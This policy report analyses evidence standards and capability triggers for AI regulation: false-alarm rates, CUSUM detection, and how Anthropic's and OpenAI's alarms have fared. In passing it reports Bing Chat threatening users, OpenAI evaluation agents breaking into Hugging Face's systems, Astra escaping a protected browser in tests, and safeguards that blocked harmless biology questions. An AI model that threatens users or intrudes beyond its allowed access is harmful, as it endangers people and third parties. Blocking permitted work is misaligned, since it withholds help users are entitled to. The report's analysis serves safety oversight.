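Politicians, investors and researchers have called for "evidence-based AI policy", usually meaning that governments should not impose demanding rules without strong evidence of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) oppose the stricter versions of this view but quote several of its supporters. California governor Gavin Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because no past data can calibrate them. Investor Martin Casado wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems.

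The most persuasive case for waiting comes from Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who ask for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". This agrees with the theory of option value, under which waiting is the right choice if a rule is expensive and hard to repeal, and better evidence will arrive before serious harm does. A rule based on a mistaken forecast may also require the wrong safeguards. While evidence is being gathered, the group wants a blueprint that sets out in advance which policies would suit which conditions.

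But the theory gives less support to waiting for proof that AI has already caused a catastrophe. Observed harm is excellent evidence, but it comes too late to prevent that harm. In the running example, a developer that waits for it does no better than one with no trigger. Waiting for harm is reasonable only if the first incidents are likely to be small enough to learn from.

Casper and colleagues argue that the demand for evidence can also prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers, because opponents can use the documents against them in court. Legislators who wait for strong evidence before requiring disclosure could wait indefinitely, because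 companies may not disclose that evidence unless they have to.

The available evidence may also understate AI's risks, because harms that are hard to measure receive less study and much AI research depends on companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not that any particular demand is wrong.

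A good safety record can mislead even when no one misuses it. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights and was destroyed on its tenth. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence about whether the risk was acceptable.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring documentation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 aims, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In this report's terms, a process rule is the first stage of a staged trigger. It imposes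 little burden if the danger is absent, and it improves the evidence for the next decision.

This argument depends on process rules imposing little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible and note that leading companies have already promised some of the most burdensome measures, but they do not estimate the burden. Independent risk assessments could be a heavy burden for a small developer. Opponents worry that information gathered under a process rule will lead to substantive rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

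The AI publication Transformer describes if-then commitments as a compromise and favours laws that require companies to make and keep them. It would leave the specific tripwires to guidance until experts know more about what to test for. It also wants legislators to start before a model crosses a tripwire, since a law might take another 24 months.

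## Repeated checks and the build-up of false alarms

A developer consults its triggers again for each new model and each danger, so even a trigger with a low false-alarm rate will eventually fire on something harmless. If the false-alarm rate is f and errors are independent from one check to the next, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks of harmless models is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The best trigger in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 41%, which gives an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in four quarterly checks. Even at a rate of 5%, the chance reaches 98% over 80 checks. Google assesses its models in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. If five developers did the same every quarter, they would make 80 checks in a year. The twelve developers on METR's list would make 192, and at a 5% rate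 they could expect nine or ten false alarms.

One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerable chance of a false alarm equally among the checks. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 80 checks below 5% would limit each check to a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. In the running example, a trigger that strict would catch 4% of hazardous models.

The growing total of false alarms is not in itself a reason to raise the trigger level. If each check leads to a separate decision about a different model, the losses add up, and the level that minimises the loss from one check also minimises the total loss from 80. Repeated checks may even justify a lower level, because a developer that has built safeguards after one false alarm can often reuse them after the next.

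### When checks share their mistakes

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a developer's successive models share much of their training and different developers often use the same tests. The table shows how the chance of at least one false alarm changes if the scores of harmless models are correlated.

| | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 checks at a 41% rate | 88% | 72% | 41% |
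| 80 checks at a 5% rate | 98% | 53% | 5% |

The expected number of false alarms is the same in every column, 1.7 in the first row and 4 in the second, but correlation makes them cluster. With a correlation of 0.5, a run of 80 checks with at least one false alarm has seven or eight on average, compared with four if the scores are independent. Outsiders who saw several developers' triggers fire in the same month might take this as strong confirmation of a danger, even though one flawed test could have caused all the alarms.

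Corrections that assume the tests are independent can therefore be stricter than necessary. *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal* (2020) notes that the usual methods can become too conservative under positive correlation. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (2019) derives a tighter limit on the chance of any false alarm when all the tests are equally correlated.

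Correlation between checks is more harmful when the hazard is present. If four independent checks each miss a hazardous model 10% of the time, all four will miss it in about one in 10,000 cases. If the checks have a correlation of 0.5, all four will miss it in about one in 110. A developer that repeats the same test therefore gets much less protection than it would from the same number of independent checks.

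### Adding up weak evidence

So far, the developer has judged each check on its own, ignoring earlier scores. But several moderately high scores in a row may be better evidence than one very high score. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to use such sequences. Researchers in this field assume that scores follow one distribution until some unknown date and another afterwards, and they look for the rule that detects the change soonest without too many false alarms.

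The best-known rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. For bell curves of equal width:

new total = max(0, old total + d′ × score − d′²/2)

The trigger fires when the total reaches a fixed threshold. The next table shows four invented quarterly scores. It uses a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 2.2, which together give about one false alarm in ten years.

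| Check | Score | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | +0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.9 | +1.73 | 2.48 (fires) |

A trigger that used one score at a time and had equally rare false alarms would need a trigger level of 1.96, so none of these four scores would set it off. At the running example's usual trigger level of 0.22, all four would set it off, but there would be a false alarm every seven months on average.

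Because every fixed threshold eventually produces a false alarm, the theory measures false alarms by the average time between them. Gary Lorden proposed this in 1971, along with measuring delay in the worst case, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give the approximate delay, which for bell curves of equal width is:

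delay in checks ≈ ln(average number of checks between false alarms) / (d′²/2)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of accumulated evidence. Each reading after the change adds d′²/2 units on average, and the logarithm is the amount required before the rule can fire. The paper looks for the point where a language model begins to make things up, and estimates that the fastest detector would need about 1.3 tokens (short pieces of text) if it allowed one false alarm per 100. A model produces that much text almost instantly, but a policy trigger may have to wait three months for each reading.

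One false alarm in ten years of quarterly checks is one in 40 checks. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7 and each check adds 1.125 units, so the delay is about 3.3 checks, or ten months. That is longer than the nine months the response takes in the earlier examples.

The approximation is too pessimistic here because it leaves out a constant that matters when delays are short. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives exact formulas for an indicator that developers could watch continuously:

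checks between false alarms = (2/d′²) × (eʰ − h − 1)

delay in checks = (2/d′²) × (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)

Here h is the threshold. Setting the first line to 40 gives an h of 3.9 and a delay of 2.6 checks, or about eight months. Quarterly checks need a lower threshold, 2.2, because the total jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, but the delay is nearly the same. This table compares the delays in months, counted from a change that happens just after a check.

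| Average time between false alarms | Approximate formula | CUSUM | One score at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 years | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 years | 16 | 14 | 31 |

CUSUM saves only about a month when false alarms come every few years, but well over a year when they must be extremely rare. A regulator might want them to be that rare because the industry has many triggers. If twelve developers each had four triggers, and each trigger averaged one false alarm every ten years, the public would hear of one about every two and a half months. Limiting the whole industry to one every ten years would increase the delay from eight months to about 18.

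Even an eight-month delay can lose most of the benefit of responding. Suppose the scores shift nine months before the hazard arrives, which is just enough time for the response. An alarm eight months after the shift leaves only one month. If each month of delay loses a ninth of the 20 units at stake, reducing false alarms from one every five years to one every ten adds 3.6 units of loss when a hazard emerges and saves 0.1 units a year in false alarms. The reduction is worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard emerging in any given year is below about 3%.

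Better or more frequent tests shorten the delay without adding false alarms. Raising d′ to 2.5 cuts the delay to about four months. Monthly checks with the original test would cut it to three and a half, but only if each month's errors were independent of earlier months' errors. A developer that reruns the same questions on a slightly updated model is mostly counting the same evidence again. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which methods designed for independent readings led to "seriously misleading conclusions" when successive readings were correlated.

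### Steady growth and changing tests

The standard theory assumes a single jump, but AI capability tends to rise gradually. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) gives an example in which ordinary methods identified a single change at roughly the midpoint of a gradual transition, and detected the start much later than a method designed for gradual change.

Liang and colleagues extended the theory to signals that keep growing after the change, and tested their method on new waves of a pandemic. Detection requires the same amount of evidence, but the evidence arrives slowly at first. Suppose d′ rises by 0.375 at each quarterly check, reaching 1.5 after a year, when the model reaches the hazard level. The first five checks after the rise begins supply 0.07, 0.28, 0.63, 1.13 and 1.76 units. The total passes 3.7 at the fifth check, three months after the model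 reaches the hazard level. By the same approximate formula, a sudden jump to that level would take ten months to detect. Gradual growth can therefore shorten the delay after the model reaches the hazard level, because some evidence has already accumulated by then.

But Liang and colleagues still assume that readings were stable before the change, with a known distribution. AI models were improving long before they came near any hazard level, so a CUSUM based on older models' scores would soon raise an alarm over ordinary progress. CUSUM is better suited to detecting departures from a trend. For example, a model reaches one of Google's critical levels when its use has made AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates. To detect this, the developer could add up the amounts by which each quarter's progress exceeds the forecast.

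Applying the theory also requires a schedule of checks. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for release. The dates depend on releases and on Google's judgement, so a delay of three checks could mean several months or more than a year. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Google's framework at 10% for evaluation frequency.

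The tests also change, and a new set of questions or a better method of drawing out a model's abilities can raise scores even if the model is no more dangerous. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) studies a similar problem in machinery, where engineers want an alarm for a faulty motor bearing but not for other changes in the signal. The paper's detection rules have to keep false alarms rare even if the irrelevant change comes at the worst possible time. An AI developer has an advantage over the engineers because it can run the new test on old models and measure how much the scores shift.

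Repeating a test does not help it detect a hazard that has no effect on its readings. Song (2026) proves in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that if a change leaves the distribution of readings the same, any rule based on those readings detects it no more often than it gives false alarms. This applies to the saturated tests and perfect imitation described earlier.

A developer might still want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) shows that no fixed CUSUM threshold can do this, because the chance approaches 100% as checks continue. The paper instead uses a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time. In one version with a 5% limit, the threshold rises from 3.5 at the first check to 10.9 at the fortieth, so detecting the running example's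 change would take about three checks at the start and almost ten after a decade. The trigger would therefore get slower as AI models become more capable.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats risk as changing throughout a system's life, rather than assuming a single jump. Its method continually updates estimates of the risk from a deployed system's data, hardware and model. The method's limits on false alarms and delay hold only under assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a frontier developer's triggers.

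### Moving the trigger after a false alarm

After a false alarm, the standard CUSUM procedure resets the running total to zero and leaves the threshold unchanged, because whoever chose the threshold already expected some false alarms. A more cautious option is to give the total a head start by restarting it partway to the threshold. Polunchenko and Raghavan note that a well-chosen head start can improve performance substantially. It would bring the next alarm sooner if the follow-up had wrongly cleared the model, but it would also cause more false alarms.

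Google's framework allows Google to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. The threshold is meant to give warning before the next full assessment. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from that level, Google may update the threshold so that the safety buffer "remains appropriate". The clause that allows this does not define "distant" or limit how far or how often the threshold may move.

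Moving the alert level is sometimes the right decision. Closer study may show that the model had memorised the test answers, or that the test was much easier than the dangerous task. In either case, the old level indicates less danger than the developer thought when setting it. A reset also makes sense if the buffer was far larger than necessary. If an alert fires 35 points below the hazard level on an index that rises 14 points a year, the hazard is 30 months away, and the developer could safely let the next alert come later.

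The new threshold still has to leave time to respond. An alert five points below the hazard level would give about four months' warning. That is enough if the next assessment is three months away, but safeguards that take nine months to put in place would be almost five months late.

With a false-alarm rate of 41%, the developer should expect some harmless models to set off the trigger, so a single false alarm is a poor reason to reset it. The table shows what happens if the developer nevertheless raises the trigger after each false alarm to the score that caused it. For that score, the table uses the average among the harmless models that would set off the trigger at each stage.

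| False alarms so far | Trigger level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 71% | 17% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 51% | 7% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 34% | 3% | 1.35 |

After two resets, the developer would have a lower expected loss, 0.90, if it abandoned the test and added safeguards to every model. With quarterly checks of harmless models, two resets would take about two years on average. Each reset might look reasonable, since a careful follow-up had just shown that a model with that score was harmless.

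Google's rule can also lower the threshold when progress is fast, but in practice most of the pressure will probably be to raise it, because a false alarm is obvious and delays a product, while a missed hazard may go unnoticed for years. A developer can resist this pressure by requiring evidence from a different test before resetting the threshold, and by recalculating both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the new level.

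### Whether people stop responding

False alarms could also lead people to ignore the next warning. The best measurements of this effect come from tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a 2009 study by the economist Dan Sutter and a co-author, who found that more people died or were injured where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. In data from 1986 to 2004, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false in 2011, about the same share as in the running example.

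By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents' beliefs about that share did not match the real figures, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This study measured people's responses and the other measured casualties, so both could be right. Together they make the effect plausible but leave its size uncertain.

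Even a modest effect would matter for an AI trigger. If past false alarms led developers to carry out only four-fifths of each response, the 90 hits in the running example would prevent 1,440 units of loss instead of 1,800. The 360-unit difference is almost as large as the 372 units lost to the false alarms themselves.

The comparison with tornado warnings is loose, because a household decides each time whether to take shelter, while a developer has promised its response in advance. Lost trust in an AI trigger would more likely lead to pressure to raise the trigger level or run more tests. If, before the first false alarm, a developer publishes the share of alarms it expects to be false, its staff and regulators will have a way to tell an ordinary run of false alarms from a faulty test.

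## How developers' triggers have performed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put stronger safeguards on models because of a trigger, often before they were sure the danger was real. The table lists four of the most important alarms.

| Date | Model | Danger | Evidence when the alarm fired | Later evidence about that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biological and chemical weapons | Close to the threshold, possibly past it | Unresolved |
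| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice | Unresolved |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | OpenAI could not rule out its highest level | OpenAI confirmed that level within a month |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | OpenAI judged that the model met the threshold | Too early to tell |

### The biology alarms

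Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is for models that might help attackers with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, which scan requests and answers and block dangerous content, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. In a post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had added the safeguards as a precaution when a model had clearly approached a threshold but the company did not know whether the model had passed it.

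Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having "High" capability in biology. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. The model did no better than its predecessors on questions about virology experiments. Its score on correcting errors in published laboratory protocols was the highest so far, but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. It answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, set by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. An earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried it on dangerous tasks were impressed by its knowledge, but found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

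OpenAI justified the alarm by arguing that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model past it. This reasoning resembles CUSUM, which adds up small changes and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit, except that OpenAI set no such limit and relied on judgement.

OpenAI has continued to treat new models as High in biology since then, including its next major reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and later all three GPT-5.6 models, even the cheapest. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI compared four test scores with trigger levels based on the performance of human experts.

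| Test | Trigger level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Three of the four scores exceed the trigger level, but Astra's does so only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. That adjustment probably did not create a false result. Astra's scores with and without it correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on the 60-question test, so Astra got 86% of the questions it answered right. It would score above the trigger level without the adjustment if the questions it refused were no harder than those it answered.

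OpenAI suspects that the last two tests in the table are saturated and may retire them. It acknowledges that wet-lab studies, in which people do real laboratory work, might eventually change its conclusion. More than a year after the first alarm, OpenAI still regarded the High rating as a precaution.

The newest results have not settled the question. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in biology again, although Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its scores on the tests for that level had fallen slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

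Anthropic has become more confident about its lower biology threshold, now called CB-1. It judged that Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. If Opus 4 could not do this, the May 2025 alarm was perhaps a year early. Whether it also counts as false depends on the period the trigger was meant to cover.

### The zone of ambiguity

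Anthropic describes its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low. But passing these tests is not enough to show that the risk is high.

An invented example shows how a test can stop being useful as harmless models improve. Suppose 10% of models are hazardous, and 99% of those pass a quick test, but only 20% of harmless models do. A pass raises the probability that a model is hazardous from 10% to 35%, and a fail lowers it to about 0.1%. If harmless models improve until 80% of them pass, a pass raises the probability only to 12%, and few models fail, so the developer seldom gets a reassuring result.

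With the running example's costs, that 12% is above the 4.8% threshold for adding stronger safeguards but below the 25% threshold for halting training. The evidence therefore clearly favours the safeguards but is ambiguous about the halt. Anthropic acted in line with this by adding ASL-3 safeguards while it was still uncertain.

Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Anthropic says this is partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

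A late result is more useful when it shows a danger, because if an older model helped novices in the laboratory, its successors can probably help them at least as much. Successors might still help novices even if the older model did not. A late trial can also show whether the original alarm was correct, which helps in judging the trigger even after the developer has made its decision.

Trials of this kind have to be large. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign novices to work with either an AI model or only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. Suppose 5% succeed with only the internet and 10% succeed with the model. Karnofsky suggested 10% as a substantial chance of success. The researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance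 level. With 50 people in each group, the chance would be only about 15%.

A trial can use fewer people if the task is easier. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, about 82 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But easier tasks resemble the real danger less, and a model that helps with one step may not help with the whole project. A small trial that finds no benefit from AI is therefore weak evidence that an alarm was false.

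### The alarm that OpenAI confirmed

The cyber alarm for GPT-6 Astra produced a much clearer result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

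Before it had an answer, OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested the model, strengthened protection for the weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that score was suspect because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led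 by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

The alarm was a hit by OpenAI's definition. Applying that definition took some judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and the expert-led attacks in the announcement covered one browser and one operating system. But the evidence is much stronger than any the companies have published for biology, because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer but cannot let a novice make a real weapon.

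OpenAI's response also resembled the staged policy described earlier. It began with steps it could take immediately, ran more tests while strengthening its safeguards, and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the alarm. It could move this quickly partly because it had been adding cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model rated High in that area.

A separate incident shows that a trigger can fire without the response covering every risk. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and no earlier model had a Critical rating. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so the weakness was in the protection around its own testing. A lower trigger level would have helped only if the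 response had covered internal use.

OpenAI paused work more broadly after the incident, in which harm was observed, than after the Astra alarm, which was a warning from a test. After the incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. In response to the alarm, it paused only work that did not meet the new security rules.

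### Why most alarms have no score

Nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from this record. The list of alarms leaves out hazardous models that never set off a trigger, so it doesn't show misses. Safeguards also make it hard to tell whether the alarms were correct.

Even without safeguards, a few years without an attack would be weak evidence against a hazard that rarely causes one. If a hazardous model without safeguards led to one catastrophic attack every 20 years on average, the chance of no attack in the 19 months from May 2025 to December 2026 would be 92%. Someone who started with a 50% probability that Opus 4 was hazardous should lower it only to 48% after seeing no attack in that time. With safeguards in place, the change should be even smaller.

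The companies' wording makes scoring harder. If a developer says only that it could not rule out that a model can guide a novice, the statement remains true even if the model turns out to be harmless, whereas later evidence could disprove a claim that the model can do this. A developer could make its record easier to judge by publishing the probability it assigned to the hazard at the time of each alarm. After enough alarms and follow-up studies, outsiders could check whether about a fifth of the models given a 20% probability had proved hazardous.

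### What "could not rule out" implies

No test can reduce the probability of a hazard to zero, so a rule to respond whenever the developer cannot rule out a danger would, taken literally, fire on every model. In practice, the developer must be treating a danger as ruled out when its probability is below some threshold, and choosing that threshold is equivalent to choosing a loss ratio. The table shows what different thresholds would mean in the running example.

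| Danger counts as ruled out below | Implied loss ratio | Trigger level | Hazardous models caught | Harmless models that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.29 | 58% | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| 1% | 99 | −0.85 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 999 | −2.39 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The same words can therefore describe a fairly selective trigger or one that fires on almost everything. OpenAI gave no probability when it announced the Astra alarm, so its loss ratio is unknown. If it thought there was a 30% chance that Astra had reached the Critical level, its response would be consistent with any loss ratio above about 2.3. Outsiders could estimate the ratio more closely if they also knew the highest probability at which OpenAI had chosen not to respond.

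The companies do not apply this rule to every threshold. Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, and left the biology safeguards unchanged. If the company saw a 10% chance that it was wrong, its decision implies that it considered a miss less than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

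OpenAI likewise treated the Critical level differently in biology than in cyber. It kept Astra at High in biology because the model did not score past the trigger level on any of the four tests for Critical, three of which were new. OpenAI said the trigger levels for the new tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A low score on such tests makes the danger less likely but does not rule it out.

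A higher standard of proof can be reasonable for a higher threshold, because the response is usually more burdensome. But missing a hazard may also do more harm, especially with novel weapons, and that favours a lower standard. A developer that used "could not rule out" for one threshold and "probably not" for another would need to explain which of these differences justified the different standards.

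In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it liked. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This compromise gave it a modest response that did not depend on a disputed verdict about the threshold. It declared the threshold met in November 2026.

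In the same month, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and added monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubted that the safeguards would be enough in the situations where they mattered most.

### What the responses cost

Anthropic reports that it put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gives no figure, and the phrase doesn't cover losses to users, which became more obvious with a later model.

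In 2026, Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, was less restricted. At launch, almost every biology question to Fable 5 went to an older, weaker model instead, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* recounts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions the safeguards affected "sometimes comically broad". Some users also reported that harmless requests stopped their sessions mid-task.

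Anthropic later narrowed the restrictions, but they still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that the model was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also considers biology and medicine the area where AI could do the most good. If the alarm was false, the loss includes any research that scientists could have done with the better model.

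A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires for a harmless model, which is different from a filter blocking a harmless question. Filters will block some harmless questions even when the model is dangerous, but they also provide protection. When the model is harmless, blocking any question has no benefit. Improving the filters or giving vetted researchers access to the less restricted model reduces the loss from blocking harmless questions in both cases. Either change raises the loss ratio and so justifies a lower trigger level.

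OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and reported that monitoring the model's use of tools required significant computing power. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. OpenAI did not publish the total burden of these delays, monitoring and interruptions, so outsiders cannot compare it with the harm the safeguards might have prevented.

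### How Anthropic loosened its policy

Some of Anthropic's early changes made its policy easier to follow. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The reasoning on response time implies that the longer interval needed three more months of safety margin, but the same revision removed the fixed buffer.

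In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change reduced the protection required once the trigger fired, though the trigger itself stayed the same.

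The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated the safeguards it would pursue regardless of what other companies did from a more ambitious list it recommended for the whole industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review those reports in some circumstances.

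Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For the last, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

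The argument from ambiguity is the weakest of the three as a reason to relax a trigger. Uncertainty doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a level, and a high loss ratio would favour acting on weak evidence. Anthropic's point is mainly about persuading others. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too, but an alarm based on "we could not rule it out" gave them little reason to accept large costs. A low trigger level can be right for a company's own affordable safeguards but still produce alarms too weak to justify expensive rules for everyone.

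The argument about cost is stronger. The next table applies the earlier rule, cost divided by harm prevented, to invented numbers. In this example, the company cares as much about harm to the public as about harm to itself.

| Situation | Cost of the response | Harm prevented | Respond above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable safeguards | 1 | 21 | 4.8% |
| Much more expensive safeguards | 10 | 21 | 48% |
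| The same safeguards, but attackers can often use a rival's model instead | 10 | 10.5 | 95% |
| Every company adopts them, so fewer customers leave | 4 | 21 | 19% |

Even a public-spirited company acting alone might therefore need to be almost certain of the danger before it adopted the most expensive safeguards. If every company had to adopt them, much weaker evidence would be enough. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would not choose the expensive safeguards in any of these cases, and would adopt even the affordable ones only if it thought the danger was more than 48% likely.

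These numbers support Anthropic's view that some responses need collective action, but they do not show that it had to give up its own commitment. The company credits the earlier policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements. Public goals may put less pressure on staff when a deadline conflicts with a release. Competitors also have less reason to make a similar promise if Anthropic can rewrite its own as the expensive levels approach.

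Anthropic argues that openly admitting the gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends could build support for better policy. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But that leaves the decision with the company that would bear much of the cost of a false alarm.
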